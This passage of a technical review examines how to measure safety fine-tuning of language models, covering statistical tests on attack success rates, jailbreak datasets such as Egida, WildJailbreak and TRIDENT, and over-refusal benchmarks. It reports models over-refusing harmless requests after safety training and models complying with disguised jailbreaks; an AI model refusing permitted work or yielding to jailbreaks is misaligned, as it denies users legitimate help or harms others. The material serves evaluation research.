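The 374 prompts with the same verdict both times show nothing about the direction of the change, so the test uses only the other 26. Of these, 18 went from harmful to safe and 8 from safe to harmful. If the tuning had no effect on the overall rate, each of the 26 would be equally likely to have gone either way, as with a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

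$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{26}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26}\approx 0.076$$

This is above 0.05, so a relative reduction of 50% on 400 prompts isn't significant here.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. They calculated how often several versions give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version's false-alarm rate averaged 2% when 5% was permitted. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided result. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it gives *p* = 0.052 for the example. The older approximate version divides the difference between 18 and 8 by the square root of 26 and compares the result with a normal curve, which gives *p* = 0.0499. Only the approximate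 version gives a significant result from the same 26 prompts, so a team should choose its test before it sees the data.

The *p*-value depends much more on the overlap between the two sets of harmful answers than on the version of the test. If all 10 prompts with harmful answers after tuning were among the original 20, the split would be 10 to 0 and the exact *p* would be 0.002. If none were, the split would be 20 to 10 and *p* would be 0.099. The ASR falls from 5% to 2.5% in either case, so readers can't check whether the reduction is significant if a paper gives only those two percentages and not the overlap.

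Readers also can't judge the difference by whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The interval for 5% runs from 2.9% to 7.1% and the simple interval for 2.5% from 1.0% to 4.0%, so they overlap even when the paired *p* is 0.002. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about a different task, where individual rates were uncertain by 15 to 25 points but paired tests still found clear differences.

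Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts a team needs. If the ASR falls from 1% to 0.5% and the tuning never makes a safe answer harmful, the exact one-sided test reaches 80% power with about 1,350 prompts instead of 3,679. Pairing saves almost no prompts if the two models' failures are unrelated.

Some verdicts will change by chance whenever the model picks its words at random. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing test results and warns that the same model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. So the training may not have caused the 8 newly harmful answers in the example. A team can check by running the untuned model twice and counting how many verdicts change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of comparison between two samples from one model.

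Miller recommends reducing this kind of noise by averaging several answers to each prompt. In his example, where the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two answers per prompt reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. Further answers help less and less, because they don't add new prompts. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this may change the rate being measured. For example, if every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful answer, a model that always gives its most likely answer could have an ASR of zero.

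All of these calculations compare two finished models. Tuning again on the same safety data in a different order could produce a model with a different ASR, and testing the same two models on more prompts can't measure that variation.

### Intervals for a relative reduction

Researchers usually calculate an interval for a relative reduction from the ratio of the two ASRs, which is 1 minus the relative reduction. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its uncertainty is lopsided. Taking logarithms largely corrects this, because a halving and a doubling are then equally far from no change. For paired data, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio *R* is approximately

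$$\text{SE}(\ln R)=\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n_1 n_2}}$$

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of prompts that changed in each direction, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of harmful answers before and after. In the McNemar example this is the square root of 26/200, or 0.36. The ratio is 0.5, and its 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 1.01. The relative reduction is therefore 50%, with an interval from 75% down to an increase of 1%.

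The interval for the relative reduction is much wider when there are few harmful answers. With 400 separate prompts for each model, a fall from 60% to 30% gives an interval from 41% to 58%. A fall from 2% to 1% means only 8 harmful answers before and 4 after, so the interval runs from a reduction of 85% to an increase of 65%.

The method fails if the tuned model gives no harmful answers, since zero has no logarithm. The relative reduction is then 100% whether the untuned model gave 3 harmful answers or 300. With 3 before and none after, McNemar's exact test gives a *p* of 0.25. Hall and colleagues warn that a common approximation makes such intervals too narrow when outcomes are rare and samples small. They suggest the bootstrap instead, which draws many random samples from the observed results and recalculates the figure for each. It can't help when the tuned model gave no harmful answers,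 because the model will have none in any of the new samples either.

### Why similar prompts count for less

All the calculations so far treat the prompts as independent, but many prompt sets contain families of similar ones. A set of 400 prompts may consist of 40 harmful requests in ten disguises each. If a model refuses one version of a request, it is more likely to refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than a new request would. Kaur uses the standard correction for this, the design effect:

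$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a ρ of only 0.1, 400 prompts provide about as much information as 211 independent ones. If all the prompts in each family always had the same result, ρ would be 1 and the set would provide as much information as 40 independent prompts.

Miller measured the effect on ordinary tests with models from Anthropic, where he works. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated without accounting for families. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Results within a family may be more or less correlated for harmful requests, so researchers need to estimate the correlation from their own results.

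Two recent studies of safety training account for related prompts with a bootstrap that resamples whole families of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports ASRs in several languages and treats all the prompts from one source as a family. It resampled the families 2,000 times, recalculated the ASRs each time and used the spread of the results as the interval. *ShallowDefend* groups conversations by harmful behaviour, but uses the bootstrap only for the average over its five test sets. Its Wilson intervals for the separate sets treat each conversation as independent, so they are probably too narrow if several conversations share a behaviour. The bootstrap also works for a before-and-after difference, provided that both models' answers for a family are drawn together.

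A clean result is also weaker evidence when prompts come in families. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts formed 52 families of ten with a ρ of 0.1. Under a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of a harmful answer vary between families, the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 0.82%. Kaur warns against the shortcut of putting the effective number of prompts into the exact formula. Here, that would give 1.1%, which is too pessimistic.

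### When a clean result is evidence of safety

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor that may benefit from the view that public prompt sets aren't enough. But the mathematics is elementary and easy to check. Kaur doesn't claim it is new and traces the central bound to a 1983 medical paper.

The argument compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, its rate of harmful answers is *p*, which is unacceptably high. Under the second, the rate is half of that. The evidence in a clean result depends on how much likelier it is under one hypothesis than under the other. For *n* prompts, this likelihood ratio is

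$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Λ₀ is the factor by which a clean result changes the prior odds that the model has the higher rate. A value near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged. The table gives the results for 520 prompts, and the last column gives the number of prompts needed for a clean result to reduce the odds tenfold.

| Higher rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | How many times likelier at half the rate | Prompts for a tenfold shift |
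|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Someone who began with even odds would put the probability of the higher rate at about 7% after a clean result in the first row, but at 44% after one in the second. Kaur concludes that existing prompt sets are adequate for harms that occur about once in 100 requests and far too small for rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, which the paper sets as the largest feasible test, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

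The factor of two between the hypotheses is a choice, and it increases the number of prompts needed. If the acceptable model's rate were practically zero, half as many would be enough. Shifting the odds tenfold at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still take about 23,000 prompts, so the conclusion about rare harms still holds. The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is also a choice. Machines can easily write more, but the prompts will tend to be similar, which brings back the problem of families.

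With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer whenever the higher rate is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, however, a single harmful answer also supports the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced more. Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a single failure therefore applies only between 0.13% and 0.27%, where the two results support opposite conclusions.

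The calculation also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers and flags none on 520 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1%, rather than 0.57%. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and real requests may differ. It also applies to one answer per prompt, so an attacker who can try many times is more likely to get a harmful answer.

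Prompts that draw out harmful answers more often can make a test more informative without making it larger. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this campaign fails, it provides as much evidence as finding no harmful answers on about 4,400 prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 1,000. The failure would provide much less evidence if the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them would require a known unsafe model and a known acceptable one. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

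## Experiments that vary the amount of safety data

A before-and-after test measures the effect of one batch of safety data on one model. To find out how much data a model needs, researchers train several copies of the model on different amounts and give every copy the same test. Plotting the results against the number of examples gives a dose-response curve, a term borrowed from medicine. The curve shows where further examples stop reducing harmful answers. A second curve shows how much the extra examples increase refusals of harmless requests.

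### A few hundred examples among 20,000

The claim that a few hundred safety examples are enough goes back to Bianchi and colleagues. They drew 20,000 general instructions at random from the Alpaca collection and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up at most about 9% of the data. They trained the open models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures. They also trained a copy of each model on the general instructions alone, which is a good control because the copies differ only in the safety examples.

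The training used low-rank adaptation, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers then tested the models on seven sets of prompts, most of them made for the study:

| Test set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 | Harmful instructions that GPT-3 wrote and people checked |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to produce hate speech |
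| I-Controversial | 40 | Instructions to defend claims on subjects such as immigration and vaccines |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Instructions to justify everyday actions, some of them dangerous |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Questions from an existing collection of harmful requests |
| XSTest | 50 | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| I-Alpaca | 50 | Ordinary instructions kept out of the training data |

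The main result is a mean harmfulness score, not an ASR. The hired workers whose questions were used for the safety data had also rated each of their conversations for harm from 0 to 4. Bianchi and colleagues trained a small model to predict those ratings and averaged its predictions over all the answers to a test set. Two sets of answers with the same mean score can have different ASRs, so these scores can't be converted into the ASRs that later studies report.

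The score began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The pattern was similar for all three models. OpenAI's moderation filter also rated the tuned models' answers as less harmful, but it isn't a fully independent check, because an OpenAI model had written the safe answers used in training. Two of the researchers compared the control's answers with those from the copies trained on 500 and 2,000 safety examples, without knowing which model had written each answer. They found the tuned models safer and saw no large drop in the quality of ordinary answers.

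The scoring model often gave high harm scores to harmless, helpful answers because it had been trained only on attempts to provoke harm. Bianchi and colleagues trained another version on data that included 2,000 helpful answers with a score of zero. This version gave harmless answers low scores, and the tuned models still scored as safer.

Adding safety data hardly changed general ability. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% for the control and 77.09% for the copy with 2,000 safety examples. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it was 79.65% and 79.33%. On AlpacaEval, ChatGPT compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The control won 30% of these comparisons and the copies with safety data won between 31% and 34%, a difference within the test's margin of error.

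Those tests don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, and the safety data made the model considerably worse at answering these. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious answers to more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts, which include questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?" A rate near 50% on 50 prompts is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but over-caution also increased as the researchers added more examples. They suspect that the safety data contained too few harmless requests of this kind. For this model and this data, 500 to 1,000 examples seem a better choice than 2,000.

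The format of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten instructions. A mixture of half questions and half instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. They concentrated on direct requests because they considered these the most common, and they expected expert attackers to find ways around the training.

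### Up to 6,410 examples of a model's own failures

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues studied jailbreaks with Egida, whose training and test parts share no topics or attack styles. The training part covered six broad topics, including violent crime, cybercrime and hate, and 11 attack styles. The test part covered illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health, with nine other styles, including two that had worked especially well against the original models. A fall in ASR on this test therefore can't come from the model recognising a template from the training part.

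Each model learned from its own harmful answers, so the four DPO datasets differ in size, from 2,153 pairs for Qwen 2.5 72B to 6,410 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The team trained each model on increasing portions of its dataset and measured the ASR each time, using Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. The same classifier had been used to select the safe answers for training, so DPO pushed the models towards answers that it classifies as safe. The team also compared the classifier's labels with human labels.

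More safety data made the models safer, and most of the gain came within the first 2,000 examples, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose ASR kept falling at a steady rate as the data grew. The Qwen 2.5 72B results are weak evidence that gains slow after 2,000 examples, because those were nearly all of its safety data.

The researchers also varied the number of topics (one, two, four or six) and attack styles (one to 12, counting plain requests as a style) in the training data, to see whether more varied data could make up for having fewer examples. More variety lowered the ASR slightly in some cases, but the number of examples had a larger effect. This is encouraging for anyone who can produce only a few kinds of safety data, though the finding comes from one collection of templates.

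The team's abstract links its prices of $3 and $20 to 2,000 examples, but the detailed account gives them for the largest runs, which took 1.59 and 10.23 hours on a single graphics processor. The prices cover only training. Across the project, the safety tests ran for 1,029 hours, while all 270 training runs together took about 45. A team drawing a dose-response curve will spend far more time testing the models than tuning them.

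### Whether "10%-30%" means points or percent

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that ASR fell by 10% to 30%. Their plots for the Egida test show ASR as a fraction, on an axis from 0 to 0.5, and the curves suggest that the reported range is in percentage points. The figures for the released models confirm this. HPAI-BSC, the Barcelona group behind Egida, published model cards (short data sheets that accompany released models) for *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO* and for Llama 3.1 70B. The table also includes the group's results for the small Llama model.

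| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 3.8% | 30.9 points | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4% | 0.9% | 26.5 points | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.5% | 12.5% | 11.0 points | 47% |

The absolute reductions run from 11 to 31 percentage points, which matches the published range. The relative reductions are all much larger than 30%. A reader who took "10%-30%" as relative would expect the small Llama model to have an ASR of at least 24% after tuning, but it was under 4%.

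The range also covers only the Egida test. On ALERT-Base, another set of harmful requests that the team combined with the same test templates, the small Llama model's ASR fell by 41 points, from 44.6% to 3.8%. On DELPHI, a set of questions about controversial issues, HPAI-BSC reports that Qwen 2.5 72B's ASR fell by less than one point, from 5.1% to 4.2%.

The abstract also gives a success rate of around 5% for the most successful attack style after training, and this figure needs a similar restriction. It fits the Llama models but can't be true of Qwen 2.5 72B. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 12.5% of the time on average across all the test styles, and the rate for the most successful style can't be lower than the average.

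### Llama and Qwen respond differently

Before the extra training, the larger models were safer than the smaller ones. According to the model card *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*, Qwen 2.5 7B began with an attack success rate of 47.1%, twice that of Qwen 2.5 72B. After training began, though, model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was already safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nine times its size.

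Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' technical reports and found none. Both developers had trained their models on about 15 trillion tokens of text and had already used DPO. The results for small and large models are also not quite comparable, because the team used different training settings for the two sizes. Small models took a step after every 8 examples. Large models took a step after every 64 and had a learning rate (which scales the size of each step) ten times as high. One pass through 2,000 examples is therefore 250 small steps for an 8B model and about 31 larger ones for a 70B model. The settings were the same within each size, so the difference between Llama and Qwen seems to come from the models.

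The large Llama model also paid the highest price. The team measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic, and on a harder subset of it. The model cards from HPAI-BSC give the following results for the two large models:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B before | Llama 3.1 70B after | Qwen 2.5 72B before | Qwen 2.5 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on OR-Bench | 0.8% | 34.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
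| Refusals on the harder subset | 2.2% | 35.1% | 10.2% | 17.0% |
| Average on multiple-choice and similar tests | 0.575 | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Word overlap with correct answers | 0.726 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

The last row comes from an exam with written answers, scored by how many words each answer shares with the correct one. The large Llama model lost 95% of its score on this exam, while its average on the other tests stayed the same. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think that over-refusal may explain the loss. Over-refusal probably doesn't explain all of it, since the model refused only about a third of the prompts designed to look toxic and should refuse exam questions less often. The researchers also note that DPO changes the style of answers, which by itself reduces the word overlap.

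In either case, this result makes the ASR of 0.9% less impressive, because a model that has largely stopped giving recognisable answers to exam questions will also give few harmful answers. Qwen 2.5 72B's ASR fell by only 11 points, but the model kept most of its usefulness. Its refusals on the harder subset rose by 7 points, which is not negligible compared with the fall in ASR.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that over-refusal by Llama 3.1 70B jumped after about 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000, while over-refusal by the other three models stayed relatively stable. Since most of the reduction in ASR came before 2,000 examples, stopping there would have kept much of that reduction while avoiding much of the increase in over-refusal.

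To go beyond what Egida could supply, the team then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the harder ones. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate remained stable even with 100,000. But these runs changed the kind of data as well as the amount, because the additional examples came from other collections and had no safety labels. They show that training can make a model refuse most borderline requests, but they are weak evidence about how many examples this takes.

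In all these tests, the team identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and it acknowledges that an answer can begin with "I'm sorry" and still help the user. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the difference between the models, which is too large to result from this method.

### WildJailbreak and its 200,000 examples

WildJailbreak is a synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts and answers. *WildTeaming at Scale* mixed 200,000 of these examples with 300,000 general ones and used them to train Llama 2 7B, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The safety data was split equally among plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain harmless requests and disguised harmless requests, so half of it taught the model when to help.

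For comparison, they trained the same model on the general data alone, on the general data with other public safety datasets, and on parts of WildJailbreak. The general data was an existing collection, Tulu2Mix, with the refusals removed. They also tested Tulu2Mix with the refusals left in. In the table, the disguised requests are 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless held-out prompts, made by the same method as the training data.

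| Training data | ASR on plain HarmBench requests | ASR on disguised requests | Refusals of disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| General data with its original refusals | 20.8% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| General data plus older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| General data plus all four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| General data plus plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
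| General data plus disguised parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| General data plus harmful parts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

With all four parts, the ASR fell by 56 points on plain requests and by 69 on disguised ones. Scores for general ability stayed about the same or improved slightly. Refusals of harmless disguised prompts rose from two to four out of 250 (0.8% to 1.6%).

These results show a limit to what increasing the amount of safety data can achieve. The plain half of the safety data was large enough to lower the ASR on plain requests to 1.9%, but it lowered the ASR on disguised requests only from 71.0% to 57.5%. A team that tested such a model only on plain requests would see the ASR fall close to zero and might conclude that it had enough safety data, even though more than half of the disguised requests still succeeded.

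The older public datasets show the same pattern. With them, the ASR was 7 points higher on plain HarmBench requests, but it fell from 66.0% to 27.3% on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts written by users, probably because the added data included prompts from the DAN collection. The full WildJailbreak mixture lowered the ASR on DAN to 14.0%, still well above the 1.7% on prompts made by WildJailbreak's own method.

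Refusals in ordinary instruction data also provide a small amount of safety training. Leaving them in Tulu2Mix reduced the ASR from 59.1% to 20.8% on plain requests and from 71.0% to 60.4% on disguised ones. Bianchi and colleagues saw something similar in Guanaco, a model trained on a public collection of conversations that apparently included some refusals. Guanaco gave 24 unsafe answers to 50 malicious instructions, while their control gave 44. If an experiment doesn't first remove such refusals, its baseline already includes some safety training, so it will find a smaller effect from the examples it adds.

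### Where the curves flatten

| | Bianchi and colleagues | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No earlier safety training | Finished assistants | No earlier safety training |
| Method | SFT | DPO | SFT |
| Safety examples | 100 to 2,000 | Up to 2,153 to 6,410, depending on the model | 200,000, half of them harmless |
| Share of the training data | 0.5% to 9% | 100% | 40% |
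| Test | Plain requests | Disguised requests, new topics and styles | Plain and disguised requests |
| Amount that gave most of the gain | 500 to 1,000 | About 2,000, except for Qwen 2.5 7B | Not comparable: the kind of data mattered more |

The two lower figures, 500 to 1,000 and about 2,000, measure different things. The first is the amount of safety data that a newly trained assistant needs to stop answering plain harmful requests, and the second is the amount that a finished assistant needs to resist unfamiliar jailbreaks. A model could not have learned much about jailbreaks from the safety data that Bianchi and colleagues used. When the WildTeaming researchers analysed 500 of its prompts, they found 66 distinct jailbreak tactics, compared with 5,688 in nearly 17,000 prompts from real users. The samples differ greatly in size, but the average prompt in the safety data also used fewer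 tactics, 1.8 compared with 6.3.

A curve can also seem to flatten when the training is still working as well as before. Suppose that every *h* examples halve the ASR. After *n* examples it is

$$\text{ASR}(n)=\text{ASR}(0)\times 2^{-n/h}$$

With a starting ASR of 40% and an *h* of 1,000, the ASR falls to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 examples. The first 2,000 examples account for 30 of the 37.5 points, or 80% of the total gain, but the next 2,000 are just as effective in relative terms, since they also cut the ASR to a quarter of what it was. For an attacker who can try many times, the fall from 10% to 2.5% may matter as much as the fall from 40% to 10%. None of the studies fitted a formula of this kind, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a threshold read off a plot of absolute ASRs can be set at too few examples.

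Small test sets make this worse. By the formula from the previous section, detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 710 separate prompts for each model. The largest test set Bianchi and colleagues used has 178. A real difference between training on 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples could easily go undetected on a set that size.

The amount of safety data a model needs also depends on how researchers count it. In the SFT experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, safety examples worked even when they made up less than 5% of the data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed general preference data into their DPO training, and every mixture they tried left the models less safe than safety data alone, whether they plotted the results against all the examples or only the safety examples. They advise dataset makers not to mix in harmless data. But they based this advice only on the ASR, and training without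 harmless data can make a model refuse harmless requests, as their own large Llama model shows. In the WildJailbreak experiment, leaving out the harmless half of the data lowered the ASR on disguised harmful requests from 1.7% to 0.2% but raised refusals of disguised harmless requests from 1.6% to 54.4%.

DPO examples are also not equivalent to SFT examples. Egida's pairs all come from a model's own failures, so 2,000 of them have a stronger effect than 2,000 requests chosen without regard to the model's weaknesses. A safer model also yields fewer pairs, because it fails less often. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest starting ASR of the four models and the fewest pairs, and its ASR was still 12.5% after training on all of them.

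## Experiments that compare kinds of synthetic data

Bianchi and colleagues' safety data and the pairs in Egida differ in number, and also in which models wrote the answers, what form the answers take, and what the requests cover. To find out which of these other differences matter, researchers keep the number of examples fixed and change the source or form of the data.

### Own answers or a stronger model's

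An obvious way to make pairs for DPO is to take the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected answer from the model being trained. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with several alternatives on six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Each model first went through SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. It then went through DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers to requests from SafeRLHF, an existing collection. The requests were the same for every model. GPT-4o rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, each model's answers to 100 AdvBench requests, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A reward model (a model trained to score answers) selected the answers labeled "best" and "worst" in the table.

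| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean ASR of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 29% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original dataset's, as people labelled it | Original dataset's | 27% | 41% | 26% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | 26% | 40% | 28% |
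| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 50% | 68% | 55% |
| The one people preferred in the original dataset | The model's own | 64% | 68% | 57% |

Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest ASR for all six models. Its lead over the mixed pools is sometimes too small to be reliable with 100 prompts, as with one Mistral model whose ASRs were 1%, 3% and 4%. The gap of about 40 points between training on the model's own answers and training on GPT-4o's is far too large to be chance, and the pattern was the same when the team repeated the experiment with requests from another collection. When the researchers built general-purpose pairs in the same ways, the source made almost no difference to scores on ordinary tests, so the problem seems specific to safety. Their tables give no ASRs from before the DPO stage, so the direct pairings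 may have made the models less safe or may just have failed to help.

The finding also depends on using a judge that reads the answers. On Llama 2 7B, a search for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 66% with the model's own answers and 64% with GPT-4o's, while the GPT-4o judge gave 10% and 53%. The judge was fairly lenient in counting attacks as successful. In one example from the paper, answers to a request for a hacking script got the top score even though they only described what such a script should do. These ASRs are therefore closer to a measure of how often the model complies than of how often it gives useful help.

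### Shortcuts in preference pairs

Wang and colleagues think that the models learned a surface difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer and the target model wrote every rejected one, the target model can lower the DPO loss on all 10,000 pairs by moving towards GPT-4o's style, without learning which content is harmful.

Two observations support this. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but fell slowly with the model's own answers. A simple linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's preferred answers from the rejected ones with hardly any overlap, but separated the model's own answers less well. Across all the models and datasets, the lowest attack success rates came with pairs that were moderately hard to separate. The rate was higher again where the classifier could barely separate the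 answers, perhaps because the preferred answers were hardly safer than the rejected ones.

The researchers then tried to find the surface difference. They started from data that paired the answers people had preferred with the model's own, which gave an ASR of 51%. The ASR was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the two answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the request. With only 100 prompts, none of these is clearly different from 51%. The researchers don't report whether the classifier still separated the answers after each change, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

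Another explanation is how the pairs were selected. In the direct pairings, the model's own answer was always the rejected one, so if it was a good refusal, training made a safe answer less likely. The reward model helped prevent this in the pools, where using other models' answers made results only 8 to 14 points worse on average. The same kind of pairing worked well for Llama 3.1 8B in the Egida experiment, where the researchers first checked that the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one harmful. That experiment started from models already trained as assistants and used a different judge, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, answers from another model can evidently work in DPO, and checking which answer is safer seems to matter at least as much as which model wrote it.

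### Requests that cover more ground

Synthetic datasets can differ in their requests as well as their answers. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, argue that most safety datasets use varied words but concentrate on a few kinds of harm and neglect jailbreaks. To build their own dataset, they had an uncensored Llama model invent scenarios for 14 kinds of harm, derive characters from the scenarios, and write harmful requests in each character's voice. They then disguised each request with one of six jailbreak methods, and replaced the original with the disguised version if that version got past Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that identify the harm and offer something constructive instead. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, has 18,773 examples.

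*TRIDENT* compared its dataset with six older ones by using 3,000 examples from each for supervised fine-tuning of a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and again only those with the highest harm score counted as successful attacks. The last column averages the attack success rates that the paper reports on seven prompt sets.

| Safety data (3,000 examples) | Where the requests came from | Mean ASR |
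|---|---|---|
| None | | 38% |
| HH-RLHF | Hired workers | 32% |
| SafeRLHF | A model, from sample requests | 19% |
| WildChat | Real users of ChatGPT | 17% |
| AttaQ | Several methods, including uncensored models | 13% |
| AART | A model, from lists of risks | 12% |
| WildBreak | Combinations of known jailbreak tactics | 10% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | Invented characters plus six jailbreak methods | 7% |

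The same number of examples lowered the ASR by 6 to 31 points. Differences in the requests don't fully explain this range. Four of the older collections contained no answers, so the team wrote answers for them using its own method. HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF came with their own answers, which may partly explain why they had the highest ASRs.

The abstract of *TRIDENT* reports a 20% decrease in ASR compared with the model trained on WildBreak. That model had just as much safety tuning, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of safety tuning itself. The decrease must be relative, since the WildBreak model's ASR was 10% and couldn't fall by 20 points. The averages in the table give a fall of 3 points, or 30%, and it isn't clear how the researchers arrived at 20%. Compared with the model trained on no safety data, ASR fell by 31 points, or 81%.

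TRIDENT-Edge's lead over WildBreak is also uneven. WildBreak gave lower ASRs on StrongREJECT and on a Chinese prompt set, and one of the sets on which TRIDENT-Edge did better contains the same kind of request as TRIDENT-Edge itself. But the lead was much larger on Gemma 7B, where the average ASR over three prompt sets was 24% with TRIDENT-Edge and 49% with WildBreak.

The team also varied one kind of diversity at a time. It made two less varied versions of the undisguised data, one by rewriting the requests in simpler words and the other by selecting requests that resembled each other. Training on either version gave a mean ASR of 19%, compared with 12% for the fully varied data. A model trained on only two of the 14 kinds of harm did slightly better on those two and worse on the others. Mixing jailbreak methods worked better than using a single one.

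Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had found that varying the topics and attack styles helped only slightly. They used DPO on finished assistants, which had presumably already been trained on many kinds of harmful request, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a base model that had not. This difference could explain the disagreement, although neither team tested it.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

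A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero on every prompt set, because a refusal never counts as harmful. It gets a perfect score and is useless. The same problem is harder to notice in a milder form. Suppose that training makes a model refuse a random share *q* of all requests, harmful and harmless alike. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}=(1-q)\times\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}$$

and the relative reduction is exactly *q*. A model that refused half of all requests at random would halve its ASR without having learned anything about harm.

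Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous only because of a word or two, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, along with questions that really are harmful. OKTest is a similar set of harmless questions. Some researchers use only the harder subset of OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark. Some papers report the share of harmless requests refused (the over-refusal rate), and others report the share answered (the compliance rate).

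A good score on these sets is no more informative by itself than a low ASR. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested several released assistants. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with 96% of XSTest's harmless questions, but also with 69% of AdvBench's harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figures were 85% and 7%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones. The difference is 27 points for Mistral and 78 for Llama, and it would be zero for a model that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random.

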